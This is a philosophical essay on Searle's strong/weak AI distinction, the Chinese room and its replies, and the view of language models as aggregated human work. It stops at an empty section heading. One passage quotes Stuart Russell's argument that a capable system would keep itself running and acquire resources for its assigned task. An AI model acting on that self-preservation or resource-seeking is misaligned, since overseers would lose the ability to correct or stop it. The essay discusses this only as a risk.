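# Strong and weak AI, and what a tool lacks that an autonomous system has

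## What do "strong AI" and "weak AI" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do what people need intelligence to do. The American philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" in 1980 to separate two claims about computers. Strong AI is the claim that a computer running the right program has a mind. Weak AI is the claim that a computer is a useful tool for people who study minds. Later writers have used the same terms to distinguish human-level machines from specialised ones, and sometimes minds from mere tools. So "strong AI is nearly here" can be plausible in one sense and unsupported in another, and two people can disagree about it even if they agree about every actual machine.

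### Searle's two claims

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) distinguishes weak AI from strong AI. According to weak AI, which Searle also called "cautious" AI, the computer's main value in the study of minds is as "a very powerful tool". For example, a psychologist with a theory of how people follow a story can write the theory as a program, run it, and see where its answers differ from those of human subjects. According to strong AI, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", one that literally understands things. Searle had no objection to weak AI and wrote the paper to argue against strong AI.

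Searle focused on programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger answer no, even though this isn't stated in the story. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a representation of what people generally know about restaurants. Searle added that his arguments would apply equally to SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program that obeyed typed commands about toy blocks, and ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychotherapist.

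According to Searle, supporters of strong AI claimed both that a machine running such a program understands the story and that the program explains how people understand it. The first claim could be true without the second, since a machine might understand stories by a method quite unlike the human one. Searle rejected both claims, using the thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. In it, a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for matching Chinese symbols and produces answers that a native speaker would accept.

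Searle used "strong AI" for a specific claim that he rejected, and later usage has mostly lost that specificity. He thought it obvious that a machine could think, since he counted brains as machines, and he allowed that a man-made machine might think too. But he denied that anything could think solely because it runs a certain program. Strong AI in his sense is also a thesis rather than a kind of product.

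Müller, in *Philosophy of AI*, places Searle's two terms in the classical tradition, in which AI and cognitive science were a single project to model human thought as computation and test the model by running it. He contrasts this with "technical AI", a collection of computer-science methods for perception, planning and action. Most AI engineering is technical AI. A phone's route planner, for example, is not a tool for studying the mind, so it is not weak AI as Searle defined it, although many people now use the term for that kind of program. Some specialists keep the older meaning. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) defines strong AI as the attempt to realise mental states in a computer and weak AI as the attempt merely to simulate them.

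### How the words moved

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig redefined the terms in their widely used textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In the chapter *Philosophical Foundations* of the second edition (2003), they define the weak AI hypothesis as the assertion that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and the strong AI hypothesis as the assertion that machines that do so are actually thinking. Their strong AI is close to Searle's but omits his clause about explaining human cognition. Their weak AI is a different claim from his. If computer models greatly helped psychologists but no computer ever behaved intelligently, Searle's weak AI would be true and Russell and Norvig's would be false. They remark that most AI researchers take the weak hypothesis for granted and do not care about the strong one.

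The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made a larger shift in meaning. In *Long Live AI*, an essay for Forbes, Kurzweil (2005) used "strong" AI for machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence. He argued from computing capacity, estimating that a functional equivalent of all the regions of the brain needs about 10 quadrillion (10<sup>16</sup>) calculations a second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020. The estimate doesn't depend on whether the resulting machine would understand anything. He called the opposite of "strong" AI "narrow", meaning machine intelligence that "equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks" (quoted from the same essay in Treder, 2005, *Advanced Human Intelligence*), such as diagnosing heart disease or landing aeroplanes.

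Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on broadly capable AI in about 2002. Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" in something close to the sense they wanted, but philosophers already used the term in Searle's sense. Its opposite, "weak", also seemed insulting to the builders of existing systems, and an odd word for a chess player as strong as IBM's Deep Blue. Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997. Goertzel describes Searle's meaning slightly inaccurately, as the hypothesis that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it has one. That is a rule about evidence, whereas Searle was describing a claim about what running a program amounts to.

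Once "strong" could mean general, "weak" came to mean narrow. Course notes from Simon Fraser University define strong AI as a system that can do everything a human can do, and weak AI as one that can do something at least as well as a human. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) mistakenly credits Searle with a division between "general-purpose" and weak AI, then a few lines later quotes his actual definition, which has nothing to do with breadth of purpose.

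Philosophers also use the newer sense. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) defines weak AI as narrower than human intelligence, as in chess computers and route planners, and strong AI as closer to human intelligence in its flexibility or generality. It reserves "AGI" for systems that match or exceed people across many tasks. The paper's claim that chatbots are making strong AI a reality is reasonable on these definitions, but a reader using Searle's definition would take it to mean that chatbots have minds.

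The meaning of "tool" has also changed. In Searle's paper, the computer is a tool for studying minds. In IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, a company explainer, weak AI is "simply a tool to be used by a conscious mind", while strong AI is itself a conscious mind. This assumes that whatever lacks a mind is somebody's tool, which Searle's definition of weak AI did not need to assume. The assumption may be true, but it needs an argument. It is least confusing to use "strong" and "weak" only in Searle's sense and find other words for the rest, as some teachers now do. One learning objective in Aalto University's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* is to distinguish narrow and general AI from the philosophical debate about weak and strong AI.

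### How current systems learn and act

People wrote the knowledge about restaurants into Schank's programs. Most current systems get their behaviour from machine learning instead. Engineers write a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and a procedure that adjusts them using examples, called training data. In a neural network, the dominant design, the parameters are the strengths of the connections between layers of simple units.

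Supervised learning is the easiest case to picture. Each example pairs an input with a correct answer, such as a photograph that a person has labeled "cat". The network produces an answer, a formula measures how far it is from the correct one, and the procedure slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the network can label new photographs, at least when they resemble those in the training data.

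A large language model learns from text in much the same way, except that nobody has to attach labels. The correct answer is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in something that a person wrote. If the model gave the actual next token a probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Reducing this penalty over an enormous body of writing produces a model that can continue almost any kind of text, including program code and answers to exam questions.

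A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes that. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

That last adjustment is usually a form of reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes whatever led to high rewards more likely. A chess program can get its reward from winning, and a coding model from whether its code passes a set of tests, so the reward need not depend on anyone's opinion.

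Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued in 1986 that neural networks cannot operate autonomously because they need a human trainer to identify the correct outputs. Russell and Norvig answer in *Philosophical Foundations* that unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labels, and reinforcement learning both work without a teacher. They are right that neither method needs labels. But people wrote the text that a language model learns to predict, and somebody decides what earns a reward, so it is less clear that these methods do without a human trainer.

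A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, developers put it in a loop. An ordinary program sends the model a task and a list of commands it may use, such as reading a file or running a test. The model outputs text that names a command. The program executes the command, adds the result to the text so far, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model outputs that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit. A coding agent is a model in such a loop with access to a codebase. The same model can also answer questions in a chat window.

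### Three contrasts

"Strong" and "weak" AI can refer to three separate contrasts: whether a system has a mind or only simulates one, whether it is general or narrow, and whether it is autonomous or a tool. Four systems are enough to show that how a system is classified on one contrast doesn't determine how it is classified on another.

| System | Mind or simulation? | General or narrow? | Autonomous or tool? |
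|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Has beliefs (McCarthy); has none (Searle) | Narrow | Runs unattended, at a temperature that the householder sets |
| Chess program | The same dispute | Narrow, even when superhuman | Tool: plays when somebody starts a game |
| Chatbot | Open | Broad | Mostly a tool: answers when somebody writes to it |
| Long-running coding agent | Open, for the same reasons | Broad | Works for hours without a person, on a task that the user sets |

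John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs, as can most machines capable of solving problems. Searle quotes this remark and objects that if thermostats have beliefs, then minds are everywhere, and a science of the mind can no longer explain what sets minds apart. Their dispute is about what counts as having a mind, not the range of tasks a machine can do. The original dispute wasn't about range either, since the program that supporters of strong AI credited with understanding was built to answer questions about simple stories. In the Chinese room thought experiment, Searle grants that the system produces flawless written Chinese but denies that it understands the language at all.

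Breadth is also different from skill. *AI as IA* (2025) classes both Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi, as narrow superintelligences, with Deep Blue the narrower of the two. Breadth therefore comes in degrees, and a 2026 language model is far broader than either. It was originally trained only to predict text, but people have written about many kinds of task, and the same network can translate a letter, explain a proof and repair a program without being rebuilt. List cites Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, the textbook author, who wrote in 2024 that people will come to see the most advanced language models of that time as the first true examples of AGI. Such models no longer fit what "narrow" meant, but calling them AGI is contestable, because equalling people across most tasks is a much higher bar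 than not being narrow, and List himself reports no consensus on how close the field is to AGI.

The third column is harder to fill in because "autonomy" can mean different things. The thermostat runs from one week to the next without anyone operating it, but its goal is the householder's. It even fits the textbook description of what AI studies, which List quotes: "agents that receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". If autonomy means running without human involvement, the thermostat has a lot of it and a chatbot has little. If it means originating or revising one's own goals, the thermostat has none, and the coding agent is hard to classify because the user supplies the task but the agent picks the intermediate steps, some of which the user never thought of. Which of these a system needs in order to count as autonomous is a matter of definition.

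Broad competence does not settle the question in the first column, because the parties disagree about what competence is evidence of. Russell and Norvig compare artificial urea with an artificial Picasso. Chemists agreed that artificial urea was urea because it had the right physical properties, but an artificial Picasso is not a Picasso, however good it looks, because its origin matters. They write that there is no convention either way for artificial minds.

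The three contrasts are defined independently, but having a mind and being more than a tool could still be connected, and Searle thought they were. He argued that people say a door "knows" when to open because tools are "extensions of our purposes". He also argued that whatever intentionality a computer seems to have (its states being about something, as beliefs and desires are) exists only in the minds of those who program and use it. If he is right, a program has no purposes of its own to act on, however long it runs unattended and however many subjects it covers.

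## Did Searle show that a program can only be a tool?

Searle argued that running a program never by itself produces understanding. Much later he argued that computers also have no motives or autonomy, because they have no consciousness. Philosophers still dispute the claim about understanding, although most agree with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese. His argument about autonomy is weaker, because a machine can pursue an outcome effectively whether or not it understands what it is doing.

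### The room and its premises

Searle imagines himself as the man in the Chinese room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch to those in another. He can tell the symbols apart only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a "script" (for example, background knowledge about restaurants), the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the rules the "program" and the symbols he hands back "answers".

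The people outside also send him stories and questions in English, which he answers too. Both sets of answers read like a native speaker's, but he understands only the English stories. With the Chinese stories, he has done everything that a computer running the program would do, so Searle concludes that the computer would not understand them either.

In 1990 Searle restated the argument as a derivation, which *Chinese Room Argument* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. In slightly simplified wording, its premises are:

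1. Programs are formal. They consist of operations on symbols that the machine tells apart by shape alone.
2. Minds have contents. A belief, for example, is about something.
3. Form by itself neither constitutes content nor suffices for it.

It follows that running a program is not enough for having a mind. Most of the debate has been over premise 3, which the room is supposed to support by having all of the form but none of the content.

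Searle then adds that brains cause minds, and infers that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's. He considers it an empirical question whether anything other than a brain has such powers, like whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's.

### Four replies

According to the systems reply, the man is only a component, like the processor in a computer. He doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rule book, stored symbols and scratch paper does. If this is possible, the room no longer supports premise 3, because the whole might understand even if one component doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do every step in his head. The man would then contain the entire system, and he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means hamburger. Searle adds that if the system counts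 as understanding because it processes information, so does a stomach, which also processes information at some level of description.

*The Chinese Room Argument* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections to the memorising move. David Cole and Ned Block argue that the man wouldn't become the system by memorising it, and that the result would be more like two people in one head. Cole argues that if people outside sent in questions such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the Chinese answers would not be Searle's, because his memories and beliefs play no part in producing them. The same program might also produce answers in Korean that describe different memories and deny any knowledge of Chinese. On this "virtual mind" version of the reply, any understanding belongs to a mind that the running program creates, so the man's ignorance is irrelevant.

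I think Cole's reply blocks Searle's inference, but it doesn't establish that any program understands anything. It shows only that the man's report can't rule out an understanding that isn't his. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that such a disembodied understanding could accompany someone's rule-following without affecting that person's own consciousness.

Defenders of the robot reply accept that form alone does not give symbols their content, but they think causal connections with things do. A computer in a body with cameras and arms might learn what a hamburger is as a child does, by seeing and handling one. Premise 1 would still be true of the robot's program, but the robot would be more than its program. Searle points out that this gives up strong AI as he defined it. He also imagines the room inside the robot's head. Some of the symbols now come from the cameras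 and others drive the arms, but the man knows none of this and still only follows rules.

Someone who wants to know whether a machine could understand loses little by conceding that a program alone could not. Putting the man inside the robot also raises the same problem as the original room. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, argued in 1988 that people understand English and brains do not, so it is a category mistake to look for the robot's understanding in whatever serves as its brain.

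The brain-simulator reply challenges premise 3. Suppose the program copies the sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain. The reply's defenders ask how the speaker can understand the story if the machine doesn't. Searle replaces the symbols with water pipes, one connection for each synapse, and has the man open and close valves until the right answer comes out. He argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation reproduces the form of the firings but not the brain's causal powers, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

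Paul and Patricia Churchland offered a related reply in 1990, describing many people working in parallel, each doing as little as a neuron does. Searle responded by imagining a gymnasium full of English speakers, none of whom understands Chinese, and claimed that the group doesn't either. Jack Copeland objects that this is the old fallacy of inferring from the parts to the whole, in a more obvious form. Cole had already challenged the intuition by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious. Those neurons would wrongly find it implausible that together they understood English.

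The rainstorm comparison isn't decisive either. A simulated storm is not wet, but a simulated addition gives the actual sum, and the two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition. Searle says the missing causal property is the brain's "ability to produce intentional states", but that describes the effect without explaining what produces it.

Proponents of the other-minds reply argue that people know others understand Chinese only from how they behave, so they should apply the same standard to a computer. Searle answers that he is asking what understanding is, not how anyone detects it, and that the room shows the behaviour without the understanding. His answer depends on the room having no understanding, which defenders of the systems reply deny. He also admits that he would credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a person in a wide range of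 ways, until he learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. His critics would credit aliens who spoke our language with understanding, and they see no reason to change that judgment after learning how the aliens work.

### Meaning that users lend to a device

Some early critics pointed out that the symbols in the room are Chinese writing, so they have meanings whether or not the man knows them. Searle answered by distinguishing intrinsic from derived intentionality, and this distinction is the basis for his view of computers as tools. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a thought has intrinsic intentionality in its own right, while marks on paper have derived intentionality because people interpret them. A shopping list, for example, is about milk only because somebody can read it.

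In a 2014 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Searle grouped computers with books and temperature gauges, whose information exists only relative to conscious minds. An adding machine that prints "4" does not know that the mark means four. The philosopher Alva Noë, quoted by the blog Utopia or Dystopia, similarly compares computers to clocks, which keep time but don't know what time it is. He concludes that IBM's Watson did not play the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and that people played it using Watson. If a machine's symbols are about something only because its users interpret them that way, then its goals are also goals only because its users interpret them as goals.

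Searle later claimed that even the formal structure of a program depends on an observer. Preston quotes him as writing that something is a symbol only relative to someone "who assigns a symbolic interpretation to it". On that view, a computer without users would be just a physical object in which voltages change, and it would not be running a program.

Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed in 2014, objects that Searle's division leaves out relational facts. Whether a substance is food depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, but it is not a matter of opinion, since sand is never food. Floridi thinks that semantic information is relational in the same way. He agrees with Searle that today's digital systems cannot think, so he is not defending strong AI.

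His point matters more for a machine that acts than for one that only prints output. A street map does nothing until somebody reads it, but a delivery robot's internal map steers its wheels whether or not anyone looks at it. If the map puts a wall in the wrong place, the robot crashes. So the map may have content that doesn't depend on a reader. Searle would reply that people built the map and chose the destination, and that inside the robot there are only electrical states causing other electrical states. But the map's connection to the wall isn't obviously a matter of interpretation just because people built the map.

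### Block's machine and language models

Even if Searle's argument fails, good conversation alone may not show that a program is intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Only finitely many sensible conversations fit into an hour, so programmers could in principle list them all, with a good reply at every point. The machine finds the conversation so far in the list and prints the next line. It would pass an hour-long test, but Block thinks it clearly has no intelligence, because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

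Nobody could build Block's machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10<sup>4000</sup> possible strings of 1,000 words, and even the few that make sense would far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, of which there are about 10<sup>80</sup>. But the machine needs only to be conceivable to show that identical behaviour can come from very different processes. Block concluded only that some internal processes don't amount to intelligence, so one has to look at how a system produces its answers. Searle went further and thought that no program could qualify, whatever its internal processes.

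Unlike Block's machine, a language model has to work out replies to prompts that nobody anticipated, because its parameters couldn't store a reply to every possible prompt. It can also hold a fluent conversation in Chinese on almost any subject, which is roughly what Searle could only stipulate in 1980. His argument still applies in form, since a person could do a model's arithmetic by hand. But a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 200 billion operations to produce one, which would take a person more than 6,000 years at one operation a second. That is a reason to distrust anyone's sense of what the man in the room would notice, though it doesn't refute Searle.

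Researchers can now examine some of a model's internal workings, as Block's argument requires. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. They identified patterns of internal activity that respond to particular concepts, traced how these patterns influence one another, and altered some of them to see whether the answer changed. When completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a pattern for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers substituted a pattern for California, it answered "Sacramento". When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model activated overlapping patterns for smallness and for opposites in all three languages. The method gave the researchers a satisfying account of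 only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A defender of the systems reply can use this. When critics divided the man into an English subsystem and a Chinese one, Searle answered that the two were not even remotely alike, since the English subsystem knew about hamburgers and the Chinese one only manipulated symbols. The model lacks this contrast, because some of the same internal states serve both languages, and changing one of them changes the answer as changing a belief would.

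Searle's defenders can reply that the researchers supplied the labels "Texas" and "smallness". The model contains numbers that cause other numbers, and Searle always granted that a running program has states that cause its next states. The substitution experiment shows that the patterns play their roles whatever anyone calls them, which is strong evidence that the model isn't a lookup table. It is evidence against premise 3 only if having content consists in playing the right role, which Searle denied.

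People will probably disagree in the same way about any finding of this kind. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues, uses the term "global workspace" from a theory of consciousness. On that theory, information becomes conscious when many specialised processes can use it at once. Someone who accepts the theory could count a workspace in a language model as evidence of consciousness. Searle could accept that the workspace exists but reject the theory, because the theory defines consciousness by what information does.

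The best evidence of what philosophers think is the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran before current chatbots appeared. About 67% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and about 18% accepted or leaned towards the view that it does. Most respondents therefore agreed with Searle about the room, but they may not share his conclusion about machines, since someone who accepts the robot reply would also say that the room doesn't understand. In the same survey, about 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and about 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that some systems of the time were.

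### From no understanding to no autonomy

Searle applied his view to autonomy in "What Your Computer Can't Know", his 2014 essay in the New York Review of Books. The essay reviewed *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that machines far more capable than people could be catastrophic. Searle thought the danger unreal. He wrote that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, 2015). He argued that a malicious machine would need a real malicious motive, which requires consciousness, and that computers are not conscious. He accepted that a conscious person could program robots to kill. According to Levine's summary in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Searle treats computers like fires and nuclear reactions, which are dangerous when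 people misuse them.

Searle argued, for example, that the chess computer Deep Blue did not literally play chess, because it was conscious of nothing. He said Garry Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing chess in order to play and win.

Even if the Chinese room argument is sound, it doesn't show that a program can only be a tool. It concerns understanding, while Searle's 2014 argument depends on consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support this shift, and that someone could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness. The Chinese room is also supposed to show only that no program is sufficient for a mind. Whether some computer's hardware has the necessary causal powers is a separate question, which Searle himself considered empirical. He thought stones and water pipes were obviously the wrong kind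 of stuff, but the thought experiment doesn't establish that judgement about materials.

His critics mostly set consciousness aside. Stuart Russell, the textbook author, wrote in a reply quoted by MIRI, a research institute focused on the risks of advanced AI, that the main worry is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions. If the machine's objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables it can affect, it will often push the others to extreme values. For instance, a delivery planner that minimises only travel time has no reason to keep fuel use or the risk of accidents low. If people care about one of those other variables, the result can be very bad for them, even if the machine has no malice. Russell adds that a sufficiently capable system would try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both would help with its assigned task.

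MIRI cites the case of Knight Capital, a financial firm that lost $440 million in 2012 when defective code in its trading software made millions of automated trading decisions in 45 minutes. The harm did not depend on whether the software wanted to trade. MIRI also uses Deep Blue to argue against Searle. Someone trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight that could crush them, directed by Deep Blue, would care how well it chooses moves, not whether it literally plays chess. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, argues more bluntly that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour and that Searle has things backwards.

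I find this a convincing reply to Searle's reassurance. He conceded in the same essay that appropriate behaviour is enough for flying planes, driving cars and winning at chess, and an aeroplane can crash without its autopilot wanting it to. MIRI adds that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves consciousness open, so showing that computers lack it would not answer Bostrom's argument.

But the critics have not shown that a machine can have ends of its own. Russell assumes that a human designer specifies the objective, and the extra goals he predicts are means to that objective. A mistake in the code made Knight Capital's software act against its owners' intentions for 45 minutes, but the software did not adopt a purpose. So such systems might still be tools in one sense, even when nobody controls them.

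Understanding doesn't seem to distinguish an autonomous system from a tool in that sense, though. An interpreter at a trade negotiation understands every word and still speaks entirely for somebody else's ends. Searle could answer that the interpreter at least has motives of her own, and that these require consciousness. If he means this as a definition of "motive", no unconscious machine is autonomous, but only because of how he uses the word. We would learn nothing from that definition about whether such a machine could keep working without supervision or change the objective it was given.

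## Why do some researchers say that AI is people's work presented as a machine's?

Searle paid little attention to whoever wrote the rule book for his Chinese room. Someone who knew Chinese must have worked out which symbols make a sensible reply, and the man inside only carries out that person's instructions. Several researchers see current AI in much the same way. People supplied the text, translations, labels and ratings that shaped a language model's parameters, and these researchers argue that what looks like a machine's intelligence is those people's combined judgement. If this aggregation argument is sound, AI is a tool for using other people's work, whether or not any machine is conscious.

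### Lanier's translators

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, uses machine translation as his main example. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) recounts that researchers tried for three decades to write a compact program that could translate between two languages using little more than their dictionaries. The attempt was reasonable, because Noam Chomsky's work in linguistics had suggested that language might have a small and elegant core, but nobody succeeded. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere collected huge numbers of translations that people had already made, and wrote programs that matched phrases in a new document with phrases in the collection. The output was clumsy but usable, and Lanier considers it a great benefit to the world.

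Lanier objects to presenting a translation service as a freestanding machine. Millions of human translators provide the examples behind it, and they have to keep providing them because slang and current events change every day. According to Lanier, companies gather fresh translations daily from people who don't know about it and get nothing for it, while translators' pay and prospects get worse. He rejects the common comparison to the makers of buggy whips, whose product nobody needed any more, because the software still needs translators.

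His argument has roughly this form:

1. The service can translate only because it draws on a large stock of translations that people made.
2. Language keeps changing, so the service needs new translations from people all the time.
3. A service that needs people's work all the time is not a freestanding intelligence but a way of delivering their work.
4. So the translation service is a way of delivering translators' work.

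Lanier also thinks that companies should pay the translators. He rejects the reply that translators already benefit from free online services, because he thinks a civilisation needs formal economic benefits as well as informal ones. This claim about fairness is independent of the rest of his argument, since someone could think that companies owe translators money even if the machine built with their translations really is intelligent.

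Premise 1 fairly describes the phrase-matching systems of the time, but Premise 2 fits language models less well. In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) point out that the most advanced language models cost so much to train that companies update them only at long intervals. A model that nobody had retrained for a year would have trouble with new names and slang, but it would still translate most contracts and recipes. So the model could not have existed without translators, but it depends only partly on their continuing to work.

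Premise 3 is the most doubtful. An interpreter who left Lisbon in 1990 and never heard Portuguese again would also miss today's slang. She needs other people's speech to stay current, but we wouldn't conclude that her translations are really theirs. For the argument to work, Lanier has to identify some further difference between her and the software.

Lanier makes a stronger case about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest books on Amazon. They learn from people's choices, but if most of those people have been choosing from what the system showed them, the system is partly measuring its own influence. He argues that nobody can tell how far this has gone, because there is no uninfluenced population to compare with. Such a system needs people whose choices it has not shaped, which is a stricter requirement than needing data.

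### A collaboration, a culture or a library

Lanier applied his view to language models in *There Is No A.I.*, a 2023 essay for The New Yorker. He describes GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, as something like a much larger Wikipedia "mashed together using statistics". He proposes treating AI as a form of social collaboration and as "a tool, not a creature". He thinks such a tool can still do harm, and compares it to Boeing's 737 MAX, on which a flight-correction feature counteracted the pilots and caused two fatal crashes. Lanier blames the way Boeing sold and documented the aircraft and trained its pilots, as well as the technology.

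Lanier is less certain than his essay's title suggests. He writes that colleagues who expect a deeper intelligence to emerge from these models aren't necessarily wrong, and that people can choose how to classify the software. When Florence Read interviewed him about the essay for UnHerd, he called his argument pragmatic. He thinks that people who see AI as an alien being feel helpless, while people who see it as a collaboration can find things to do about it. That may be a good reason to describe AI as a collaboration, but it doesn't show that the description is true.

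Lanier wants people to trace a model's output to its human sources, an idea he calls "data dignity". If a chatbot threatens somebody, a useful explanation might be that it was imitating a certain piece of fan fiction. If a model makes a film of someone's children among talking cats in the style of an oil painting, a few painters, cat portraitists and voice actors might deserve credit and perhaps payment. Supporters of data dignity disagree about how detailed the accounting should be, since billions of people have contributed something to a model's grammar.

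Farrell and Shalizi cite 2023 work by Roger Grosse and colleagues on influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would have changed if a particular document had counted for more in training. Someone with both the model and its training text can already use these functions to partly trace an answer to individual authors. But a list of sources doesn't show that the model added nothing, since novelists also have influences that biographers can trace.

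Lanier also told Read that these models contain no actual representation of anything and only mash things up. The later Anthropic experiment on state capitals is evidence against this, because swapping one internal pattern for another changed the model's answer to match. A model that only recombined fragments would not respond so neatly. People wrote everything from which the model learned about state capitals, so Lanier's claim about where the knowledge came from still holds, but he was wrong about how simple the machinery is.

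Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley and Inria in Paris, holds a more cautious version of the view. Jordan (2025), in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, calls a language model a "collectivist" artefact. Somebody who uses one is implicitly dealing with a vast number of people who contributed facts, opinions, turns of phrase and creative works. Where these contributions agree, the model turns the agreement into abstractions, which make it seem more like a person. Jordan thinks comparing a model to a culture is just as valid as comparing it to a person, since cultures also hold stories and opinions and can even have personalities. He is adding to the comparison with a person, whereas Lanier wants to replace it.

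Like Lanier, Jordan asks what contributors get in return. Search engines used people's writing for free but sent readers to the writers' websites. A chatbot answers the question itself, so writers lose those visitors too. Jordan wants to design markets that pay contributors. His example is United Masters, a music company whose board he sits on. It matches musicians with brands and pays an artist when a brand uses their song.

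The most developed version of this view is in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a *Science* article by a political scientist, a developmental psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). They argue that it is a mistake to see large models primarily as intelligent agents. The models are cultural technologies because, like writing, print and libraries, they let people use information that others have gathered. They are also social technologies because, like markets and bureaucracies, they reorganise that information into something that large numbers of people can act on. The price of coffee, for example, combines what many growers and traders know, though nobody thinks of it as a mind. When frost damages a harvest, the price goes up and people buy less coffee, even if they have never heard about the frost.

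Farrell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot to help write a cover letter for a job. They say the applicant is really in a relationship with thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's answers, even though the applicant seems to be dealing with a machine. Similarly, someone who asks for a few lines of code is drawing on programmers who answered questions on the website Stack Overflow.

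Shalizi (2025), a co-author of this paper, comments on it in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*. He compares language models to library card catalogues, which also connected people with the works of other minds, and thinks that worrying about language models becoming uncontrollable makes as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues "going feral". The joke depends on the two being closely similar. An applicant could use a card catalogue to find a book of model letters, but the catalogue could not write the letter, and Shalizi and his co-authors accept that models transform what they store in ways that catalogues don't.

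### Coarse-graining

Farrell and Shalizi use the term "coarse-graining" for what language models share with markets and bureaucracies. A coarse-graining is a simplified representation of something complicated, meant to keep its most important features. Macaques produce one by exchanging signals of submission. The signals give the troop a rough common ranking of who would beat whom, so a monkey can decide whether to fight without remembering every past encounter. A country has too many people for anyone to track this way, so its inhabitants and officials rely on prices, census categories, opinion polls and official statistics.

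Every coarse-graining loses details that nobody can recover from the summary, because many different situations produce the same one. The lost details can matter a great deal to some people, as Farrell and Shalizi illustrate with the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers would not have to inspect it. Suppose the top grade allowed up to 2% dirt. The owner of a grain elevator could buy one load with 1% dirt at the top price and an equal load with 3% at a lower price, mix them, and sell it all as top grade. Farmers felt cheated, but they found it hard to explain what was wrong with a system that looked purely technical.

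On this account, a language model is a coarse-grained summary of the text its developers trained it on. Training favours good performance on average, so the model tends to do worse with anything rare in that text, such as the problems of a small minority, and its output may not show this. Officials who used a model to summarise letters from the public could therefore get an accurate picture of the common complaints but miss the one letter that described a new problem.

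This explains a lot about how language models fail, but it doesn't show that they are tools. Farrell and Shalizi themselves say that no organism can take in the full detail of its surroundings. Macaques act for themselves while relying on coarse-grainings, so a language model might too. They also say that existing AI, like markets and bureaucracies, lacks intentions, even though people often talk about them as if they had plans. That may be right, but summarising doesn't imply a lack of intentions.

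### Who does the work, and when

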